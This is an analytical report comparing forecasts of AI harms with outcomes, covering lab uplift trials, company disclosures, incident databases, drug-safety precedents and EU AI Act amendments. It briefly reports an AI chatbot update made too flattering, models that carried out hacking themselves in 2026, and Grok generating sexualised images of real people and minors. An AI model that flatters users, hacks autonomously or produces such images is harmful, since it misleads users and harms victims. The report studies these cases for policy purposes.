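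Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast the result. These are the median forecasts:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the overall forecast had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded. Four did, compared with five of the 76 without it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because the work no longer seems hard to people who do it every day, though only 17 virologists took part.

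AI may still have helped the novices. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters' medians imply a factor of about 2.25, which is inside that range. The trial shows that the forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but it doesn't rule out that they were right about the relative benefit. The models tested are well over a year old, and newer ones may help more.

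AI already helped novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% for those who had only the internet. But a model that can answer virology questions can't necessarily teach hands-on laboratory skills. In the laboratory, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

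The most important forecast is the hardest to score. The experts in the 2025 study put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. AI has matched them. But when Parry and colleagues asked a different panel some months later about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median estimate was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the panel saw the trial's results.

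Suppose the true probability of an epidemic is either 0.3% or 1.5% a year. The probability of a year without one is then either 0.997 or 0.985, so such a year is only about 1.2% more likely if the lower figure is correct. It would take nearly 250 years without an epidemic for the record to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. A forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner cannot settle the matter either, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no clear relationship to people's views about long-term risks.

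### What companies told investors

All these forecasts concern a few well-known dangers. Allmendinger and colleagues' study of company reports covers a far wider range of harms. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings that 328 companies had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. The researchers sorted incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk and checked whether they matched:

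| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed in the next report | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed in the next report | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies had therefore disclosed the type of risk in advance for 44.8% of incidents. The figures given earlier, 67% for system failures and 2% for harms to society, also count risks that companies disclosed only afterwards. Counting only advance disclosures gives 62% and 1%, which are better measures of foresight.

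Chance doesn't explain that gap. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, the figures were 54% and 29%. Companies did slightly better than chance at warning of system failures and far worse at warning of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

The share of incidents with no disclosure before or after fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This seems to have happened more because many legal departments added a paragraph about AI at the same time than because companies got better at foreseeing harm. Nearly all of the companies' new warnings date from after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% of them appeared in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year.

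Broadly worded warnings make a company look as if it foresaw more than it did. Microsoft told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed" before its Bing chatbot began inventing things in long conversations, and the study counts this as a match between warning and harm. But Microsoft had already used the same sentence in 2018, and it would cover almost anything that could go wrong.

Disclosures can also understate what a company foresaw, because few individual accidents matter to investors in a company the size of Amazon. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, though its engineers surely knew that warehouse machines can injure people. Tesla had disclosed the risk for 93% of its incidents, mostly crashes that involved its driver-assistance features. It had warned of such crashes in its reports for years, and a crash threatens its main business.

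The study provides little evidence about deliberate misuse. Misuse makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those the researchers could match, largely because the records often don't name the company whose AI a criminal used. The sample also leaves out OpenAI because it didn't file such reports, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

The limited evidence suggests that developers pay too little attention to misuse. Pooja Rao and colleagues showed in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* that model cards give little attention to fraud and manipulation. For 42% of incidents of that type in the disclosure study, companies disclosed the risk neither before nor after the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because the victims of a scam bear the loss and the company rarely does. Fraud was prominent in the forecasts of 2018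 and 2019, but that knowledge hadn't reached the people who fill in model cards.

### What the incident databases can't show

Counting the harms that forecasts missed requires a record of harms, and the public incident databases are the best available. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified what had gone wrong in 499 incidents from two of these databases. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents. In most cases the people harmed had never used the system, such as victims of fake pornography or voice cloning. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds had instead found mostly accidental harm to users.

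Li and colleagues attributed only six incidents to "unanticipated use", meaning that the developer had failed to foresee a plausible use. The researchers worked from public reports and couldn't see what developers had considered before release, so the low count doesn't establish that developers foresee nearly every use. Hindsight may also have lowered the count, because a scam seems easier to foresee after it has happened.

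The databases also depend on press coverage. Journalists write more about large companies, English-speaking countries, and deepfakes of celebrities. Employees who secretly use AI at work have a strong reason not to report its mistakes. Companies rarely report incidents either. Allmendinger and colleagues found that they had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents themselves. Some entries may not describe a real harm. In one, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down. Nobody knew whether that was the wrong decision, so Li and colleagues assumed it was.

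The most important gap is harms that build up slowly. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they leave out harms such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, or loneliness among people who talk mainly to chatbots. A correct forecast of such a harm will look like a false alarm when checked against these databases. They also don't record how many people used a system without trouble, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a harm is.

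### What forecasters tend to get right

Kind, timing, scale and perpetrator are separate parts of a forecast, and forecasters have not been equally good at them:

| Forecast | Kind | Timing | Scale | Perpetrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use of AI (2018) | Right | No dates for attacks | No figures | Partly right |
| Misuse of language models (2019) | Mostly right | Too early | Wrong emphasis | Partly right |
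| Deepfakes in the 2024 elections | Right | Right | Much too high | Rarely specified |
| AI matches virologists on a test | Right | Too late | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| AI helps novices in a laboratory | Unclear | Not applicable | Too high | Not applicable |

The kind of harm is the easiest thing to predict correctly, partly because kinds can be very broad. Using 24 types of risk, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies failed to disclose 98% of harms to society. When the researchers merged the types into seven groups, the figure for the same company reports fell to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots now counted as a warning about damage to the news. Numerical forecasts can also depend on definitions. The Commission's estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk depends on what counts as one application.

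Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly models would improve and overestimated how much damage people would have done with them by now. These few cases don't prove a pattern, especially since people remember dramatic warnings and forget modest ones, but there is a plausible explanation. A model's test score depends mainly on its developer, whereas harm requires someone to want to cause it, get useful help from the model, carry out the plan and find an unprotected victim. If each of those four steps has a 50% chance of success, a model that is fully capable of helping will lead to harm only about 6% of the time. Forecasters who concentrate on what the model can do will expect far more harm.

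By the same reasoning, past false alarms would be a bad guide when a step needed for harm becomes easier or unnecessary. GPT-2 did little harm while it took skill to use, and that changed when OpenAI offered its successor through a simple interface. In the 2026 break-ins, the models did the hacking themselves, so the harm no longer required two of the four steps, a person who wanted to do it and a person able to carry it out.

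## How well harms were foreseen in drugs, chemicals and other technologies

Forecasts of harm have a much longer record for medicines than for AI. Companies must test a new drug on people before selling it, regulators approve it for a stated use, and both then monitor it for decades. Drug companies and regulators should therefore be as well placed as anyone to predict harm before release.

### Medicines after approval

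A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals. In phase 1 it gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. In phase 2 it treats up to a few hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work and what side effects appear. In phase 3 it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally expected at least two well-controlled trials before approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. The Hospitalist reports that most of these decisive trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

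Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They found that 32% of the drugs had at least one safety event after approval (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's strongest label warning) and 59 safety communications, which alert doctors and the public to a risk.

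Downing said that the risks emerged an average of four years after approval, by which time many patients had taken the drugs. But he also took the number of discoveries as a sign that the FDA was doing its job (Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*). He has a point, because a regulator that never looked for side effects would appear to have a perfect record. Safety problems were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved through an accelerated process or close to its deadline, so hurried reviews may miss more risks.

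Figures in other studies range from 4% to 69%, mainly because the studies count different things. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers cancer drugs, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers treatments for rare diseases, and *How safe are new drugs?* covers new drugs in Canada.

| Drugs | What counts | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
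| New US drugs, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32% |
| US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | Any safety action, including ordinary warnings | 69% |
| The same cancer drugs | New boxed warning | 12% |
| US orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | Any safety change to the label | 69% |
| The same orphan drugs | Boxed warning, suspension or withdrawal | 14.5% |
| New Canadian drugs, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal for safety reasons | 3.6% |

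Regulators rarely reversed their judgement that a drug was worth selling, but they were much less reliable at judging how serious its side effects would be. Of the 31 orphan drugs in the 14.5% row, 23 already had a boxed warning that the FDA later strengthened, and only eight received their first. In *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, 14 of 19 new boxed warnings followed an earlier, milder warning about the same risk. Like the forecasters of AI misuse, drug regulators seem better at predicting the kind of harm than its scale.

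### A side effect that strikes one person in 10,000

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and the company tests it on 3,000 patients. The chance that none of them has liver failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

so the trial will probably find nothing. By the rule of three, the company would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure.

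Seeing one case wouldn't settle the matter either, because people also fall ill without the drug. The company has to compare patients who take it with patients who don't. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (p + q) / (q − p)²

patients, where p is the rate of the illness without the drug and q is the rate with it. If the drug adds one case per 10,000 patients, the numbers are:

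| Rate of the illness without the drug | Patients needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 100 | 16 million |

The drug does the same damage in every row, but it is far harder to detect when the illness is common. A drug that occasionally causes heart attacks in elderly patients can therefore escape notice for longer than one that causes a very rare illness. Enrolling more patients doesn't help if the side effect takes two years to appear and the trial lasts six months.

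The 1976 US swine flu vaccine had a side effect of the bizarre kind, a rare nerve disorder called Guillain-Barré syndrome. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that it affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 people who had the vaccine, but fewer than one in a million of those who hadn't. A trial of 3,000 people would have had at least a 97% chance of finding no cases. The government suspended the programme that December, after vaccinating about 40 million people. The link became apparent within months only because the disorder was otherwise so rare.

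### Medical devices that use AI

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, mainly by their intended use and its risk, much like the AI Act's tiers. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require the maker to test a device prospectively on people, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Instead, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which includes having the same intended use.

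*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a published clinical study and 7.8% for those without one, but much of this gap disappeared after adjustment for other differences. The estimated chance of a recall in the first year for a typical device was then 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and both estimates were very uncertain. Clinical testing probably helps, but we can't tell from these data how much.

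Whether a device included hardware made a bigger difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. Software may be safer, but its failures are also easier to overlook. Hospital staff will report a scanner that overheats, but they may not notice for years that a program misses slightly too many tumours. Ren and colleagues searched two collections of safety reports and found nothing about 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

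Reports for 31 devices described a problem with how people used the device, such as a use its maker hadn't expected. Companies recalled 12 of these devices (39%), but only 3.6% of the others. Ren and colleagues suggest that these problems may arise when a device is used in a setting unlike the one it was designed for, which would fit the uneven record of the Epic Sepsis Model. But because there were so few recalls, the adjusted estimate ranges from no extra risk of recall to about eleven times the risk.

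The study didn't compare recall rates between classes, so none of this shows that the FDA puts AI devices in the wrong ones. But the classes can't do much to separate risky AI devices from safe ones, because nearly all AI devices are in the middle class. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* counted more than 878 there by March 2024. Recall rates as different as 2% and 12% therefore occur largely within one class.

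### Ignored warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, studied harms that had already happened and looked for earlier warnings of them. It published 14 case studies in 2001. A second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added others, including lead in petrol, mercury and the pesticide DDT.

The European Environment Agency calls most of these cases "false negatives", although somebody had forecast the harm and the authorities had failed to act on the warning. The agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* cites the preface to the first volume, according to which a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. Better forecasting would have done little to help the people harmed in such cases.

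The agency's choice of cases makes early warnings look more accurate than they are. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* notes that the 2001 volume studied technologies that had already had unwelcome consequences. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 early warnings and 100 prove correct. A book about 14 disasters will draw all its warnings from those 100, and its readers may conclude that early warnings are nearly always right. The book can show the harm done by ignoring a correct warning, but a regulator also has to distinguish the 100 correct warnings from the other 900.

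The editors of the first volume did ask industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't real. Four cases passed:

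- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the US required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. It apparently does so by a mechanism that doesn't matter in humans.
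- From the late 1960s the FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation for about 20 years, because of doubts about consumer safety that later reviews rejected.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. The evidence for another third was still unsettled. The rest failed for other reasons, often because no regulator had acted.

Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases doesn't measure how often warnings are wrong, although they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". They were studying overregulation, so they counted a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it. This excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which was plainly a false alarm, because no health authority had restricted the vaccine. They also excluded about 30 unsettled cases, some of which may yet prove harmless. Their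 list drew on critics' complaints, so it leaves out any false alarm that nobody wrote about.

The swine flu decision shows how sensible people can raise a false alarm. The virus resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and every new flu strain scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. This would have kept the decision reversible, much as Collingridge recommended, and spared people the side effect. But officials feared that a stockpile would reach people too late, as the vaccine had in 1957, when massive outbreaks began with only about a quarter of it given.

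### Lead in petrol

Some harms come from the number of people using a product, so tests on individual users may not reveal them. One car running on leaded petrol does no noticeable damage, but millions of them spread lead through the air, dust and soil of cities.

Collingridge was right that nobody could have foreseen the harm from leaded petrol in 1908, but companies didn't start selling it until 1923, and experts warned about it almost at once. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before anyone reacted.

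A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined about 250 drivers and garage workers and found no good reason to ban leaded petrol. It cautioned that the result might be different if leaded petrol came into wide use over many years, and it asked for more research. Sales still went ahead, and leaded petrol soon became standard.

Experts who assessed leaded petrol in the 1920s mostly looked for adults with visible symptoms. They didn't foresee the most important harm, which was to children who seemed healthy. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues showed that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests, even though none of them had symptoms of poisoning. By then the US had begun to phase out leaded petrol, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. The European Environment Agency includes leaded petrol among the cases where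 there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

Leaded petrol caused harm when used exactly as its makers intended. To predict that harm, a regulator would have had to consider what would happen if everyone used it, as well as what it was intended for.

### Scoring old forecasts of new technology

To predict a technology's harms, it helps to know what the technology will be able to do and when. Several researchers have scored large sets of old forecasts of this kind:

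- Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that two futurists had forecast in 1967 for the end of the century.
- Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied which features of a forecast go with accuracy.
- Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to space technology.
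- Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020.

Their success rates range from 14% to 76%:

| Study | Years ahead | What counts as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albright | 33 | Judged good and on time | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | 1–10 | Date off by no more than 30% of the period | 38–39% |
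| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | 10 or more | Same, or within the range forecast | 33–37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | Working system exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of this spread comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti left out vague forecasts, removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", and counted a technology as available if any developed country had a tested prototype. One of their five sources was a novel. They acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that appeared but that no one had forecast.

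Findings differ on how the time horizon affects accuracy. Fye and colleagues found that long-range forecasts did much worse, but Mullins found about the same success rate at 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. The 30% rule is more lenient with distant forecasts, since it allows a ten-year forecast to be off by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. Errors can therefore grow with the time horizon even if the success rate under that rule stays the same.

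Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, and expert opinion only 17%, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. The study concludes that every method beats guessing, but its test of expert opinion showed only that it wasn't clearly worse than guessing.

*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is more sceptical about studying old forecasts. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the study by Mullins, but found its estimate of how accurate guessing would be unconvincing. It decided that it could learn little from old forecasts, because most were vague, few came with probabilities, and the forecasters often had no strong incentive to be right.

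Few studies count what forecasters missed. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, did so for the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's *Technology Review*. Only four of the picks had reached sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies the magazine hadn't picked had become big businesses.

Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than most. Albright judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, and Kott and Perconti gave information technologies an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. Albright suggests this is because computing had long followed steady trends in capability and cost, which forecasters could already see in 1967. That fits the more recent tournament, in which extending the trend beat most individual forecasters. But these studies scored forecasts of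 what machines could do. Someone who knew in 1967 that computers would become cheap and connected would still have known little about how people would use them to hurt each other.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A drug's label specifies a dose, a kind of patient and a condition. Trial results are useful because later patients will mostly resemble the ones in the trial. Doctors can also prescribe a drug for conditions not on its label, but at least they know the patient. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a dose, a patient or a condition. One person asks a chatbot to translate a menu, and another talks to it for six hours a day because he has nobody else. We would learn very little about one use from a trial of the other.

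A drug also stays the same after approval, so evidence about it can build up for decades, whereas AI developers often replace a model within months. If a model's risks took four years to emerge, as they did for the average drug in Downing's study, most of its users would have moved to a different model by then, and researchers would have to work out whether the finding still applied.

A phase 3 trial records what happens to patients, whereas most tests of AI models before release record only the model's answers. In that respect, these tests are closer to the studies of saccharin in rats, which correctly found a cancer risk in rats that did not carry over to people. Uplift trials and staged releases are more like clinical trials, but they are usually small or short.

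AI developers also have some advantages over drug companies. They can put 30,000 questions to a model in an afternoon, while a drug company would need years to recruit 30,000 patients. They can also withdraw a faulty version of an online service from every user in about a day, as OpenAI did with the update that made ChatGPT too flattering. They should therefore be able to deal with rare mistakes in individual answers better than drug companies deal with rare side effects.

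AI developers are likely to be worse at detecting harms that develop slowly in people. Suppose a chatbot makes one user in 10,000 severely depressed. Depression is common, so to detect the increase, a developer would need to compare millions of users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot, and its conversation logs only cover users.

AI systems with a narrow purpose are much more like drugs. A sepsis model is used for a defined kind of patient and a defined decision, and a hospital could run a proper trial of it. Even then, experience with medicines suggests that some serious risks would be discovered only after years of use.

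## How the categories change after an unforeseen harm

When the FDA learns of a new side effect, it can strengthen the warning on a drug's label without a new law from Congress. The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar but much narrower power to change the list of high-risk uses. For many new harms, the Commission can only propose a change, which the European Parliament and the national governments must then pass.

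### From an incident to an amendment

The process starts with the provider of a high-risk system, who must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. The European Parliament and Council have given the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for these plans.

If the system causes a serious incident, the provider must report it to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death. National authorities pass the reports on to the Commission. Under the 2026 amendments, most companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will report directly to the Commission's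 AI Office.

Suppose the CV-ranking program marks down applicants with foreign surnames. That probably breaks discrimination law, so the provider would have to report it. But if the meeting summariser leaves out a penicillin allergy and a patient dies, its maker has no such duty, because the summariser isn't high-risk. Authorities will therefore hear most about the systems that legislators already considered dangerous. Even those reports will be few before December 2027, when the duties for high-risk systems begin.

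*Article 112*, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the uses in Annex III or the prohibitions in Article 5. Article 7 lets it add, modify or remove Annex III uses by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period to six.

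Under *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can add a use to the list only if the systems pose at least as much risk as those already on it and are "intended to be used in any of the areas listed in Annex III". The 2026 amendments didn't change this wording, so the Commission can't add a use outside the eight existing areas, however dangerous it is.

The Commission's power to add systems to the list under Article 7 depends on intended use, as the list does. Harm in one of the eight areas is therefore not enough to add a system. If recruiters all over Europe began using meeting summarisers to choose between applicants, the harm would fall within employment, which is one of those areas. The Commission still couldn't use Article 7 to make the summarisers high-risk, because their makers intend them for meetings.

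| Change needed | Scheduled review | Who can make the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new use within the eight areas | Every year | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| A ninth area | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Parliament and the Council |
| A new prohibition | Every year | Parliament and the Council |

The Commission may propose a ninth area before the 2028 review. If it waits until then, the date of any change depends on how fast the legislators work. The 2026 amendments took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, and the original Act took 39. At those speeds, a ninth area proposed in August 2028 would enter into force between April 2029 and November 2031, and companies would probably get extra time to comply.

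The Commission may not be able to use Article 7 yet. The Act gave it the power for five years from August 2024, but artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the article as applying from 2 December 2027, along with the other rules on high-risk classification.

### The first yearly review

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is the first of the yearly reviews. It came out on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission had no incident reports from providers, so it used the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development's public database, which draws mostly on news stories.

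The database had 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. The Commission set aside almost half because they were outside the Act or because other EU laws dealt with them. It examined about 30%, or roughly 1,100, in more detail. About two-thirds of these concerned actual or possible prohibitions, and the rest fell within the eight areas of Annex III.

Some of the incidents within the eight areas didn't clearly match any listed use. A significant number involved political disinformation, which belongs under democratic processes but isn't clearly among the uses listed there. Respondents to a public consultation also pointed to tenant-screening software and to insurance other than life and health. The Commission decided to keep watching these uses and added none.

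The Commission sorted the incidents into six categories, but none was for harms that fell outside the Act's eight high-risk areas and warranted high-risk duties rather than a ban. Such incidents had to be classed as possible prohibitions, matters for the transparency rules, or outside the Act. The Commission had a legal reason for leaving this category out, since it doesn't have to review the areas until 2028, but the omission means the yearly review can hardly show whether the Act needs a ninth area.

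The consultation was also a weak test of whether people were satisfied with the list. About 20% of the 547 respondents suggested new uses or areas, and the European Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list.

Most national governments thought it too early to change anything, because neither the high-risk rules nor enforcement of the prohibitions had started. That is a fair reason not to judge how well the rules work yet, but a weaker one for leaving a use off the list, because seeing that the list doesn't mention tenants requires no experience of enforcement.

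### Sexualised images of real people

According to Euronews (2026), apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude became popular in 2017, and by 2026 people had downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times. The harm was therefore well known before the Act existed. Then, in late 2025, a mainstream product began offering fake nudes to anyone who asked.

That product was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into the social network X. Users could give Grok a photo of a real person and tell it in a few words to undress that person. On 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still making sexualised images of famous women and of minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital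 Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, explains that image generators were in the transparency tier. In January 2026, even the duty to mark their output as artificial would not take effect for another seven months. It would have done little for the victims anyway, because a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her isn't much better off if the file is marked as fake.

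The Act already banned systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but the Commission's review concluded that these bans don't cover sexual deepfakes, because the system doesn't manipulate the victims into doing anything, and they may never have used Grok at all. Article 7 couldn't be used either, because making pictures isn't one of the eight areas. Closing the gap therefore required new legislation.

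| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 | Nudification apps become popular |
| June–July 2025 | Respondents to the Commission's consultation raise AI-generated nudes |
| Late 2025 to January 2026 | Grok users create sexualised images on a large scale |
| January 2026 | xAI announces technical restrictions |
| March 2026 | Parliament proposes a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council agree on it |
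| 20 May 2026 | The Commission's yearly review reports a "potential regulatory gap" |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council adopt the amendment |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The review meant to find such gaps reported this one 13 days after legislators had agreed to close it. Its incident data ended in May 2025, about seven months before the Grok scandal, but already contained many cases that the Act didn't clearly prohibit, including deepfakes of this kind. Also in May 2025, most of the governments at a meeting on the prohibitions saw no need to change them.

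The legislators moved quickly partly because they already had a suitable bill. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, mainly to simplify the Act and postpone the high-risk rules. Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament in charge of the bill, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law" and used the bill to address it. If the scandal had broken a year later, the ban would probably have needed a separate bill.

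Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed new legislation. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service. X published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". This is good evidence that X neglected its existing duties, but enforcing them wouldn't have been enough, because they apply only to very large platforms and so don't cover a small website that exists to undress people in photographs.

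### What the new ban can and can't correct

Under the ban, the provider of a general image tool needs safeguards that prevent misuse and that "correct observed or reported misuse". If users discover a new phrase that gets round the filter, the provider has to respond without waiting for a new law. The European Parliament and Council list measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and giving people a way to report abuse. The safeguards have to keep up with the state of the art, so the standard should rise as the technology improves. This seems a better way to deal with unforeseen misuse than a list that legislators must amend each time.

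The ban is also limited to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the notorious Grok images put women in bikinis or underwear. A tool that makes only pictures like these may still be lawful under the AI Act, although other laws may protect the women.

Companies' own corrections can be faster but less reliable. xAI announced its restrictions within weeks, but in June dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to a *Wired* investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly.

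The law may have similar trouble. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. One day is too short a time to judge the ban, but *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Tech Policy Press) reports that a national regulator said in June that the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office wasn't fully settled. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which will matter more to a company like xAI than to an anonymous website outside Europe.

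### Chatbots and people in distress

Warnings about chatbots and vulnerable people are much older than the Act. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it and said so at length in a 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. More specific warnings came in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act:

| Date | Step |
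| --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority acts against Replika, a companion chatbot, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people |
| March 2023 | The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reports the suicide of a man who had talked for weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai |
| October 2024 | A mother in Florida sues Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son |
| August 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old in California sue OpenAI over his suicide |
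| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes figures on users in distress, and California passes a law on companion chatbots |
| November 2025 | A New York law on AI companions takes effect |
| 1 January 2026 | California's law takes effect |
| May 2026 | The Commission decides to keep monitoring such chatbots |

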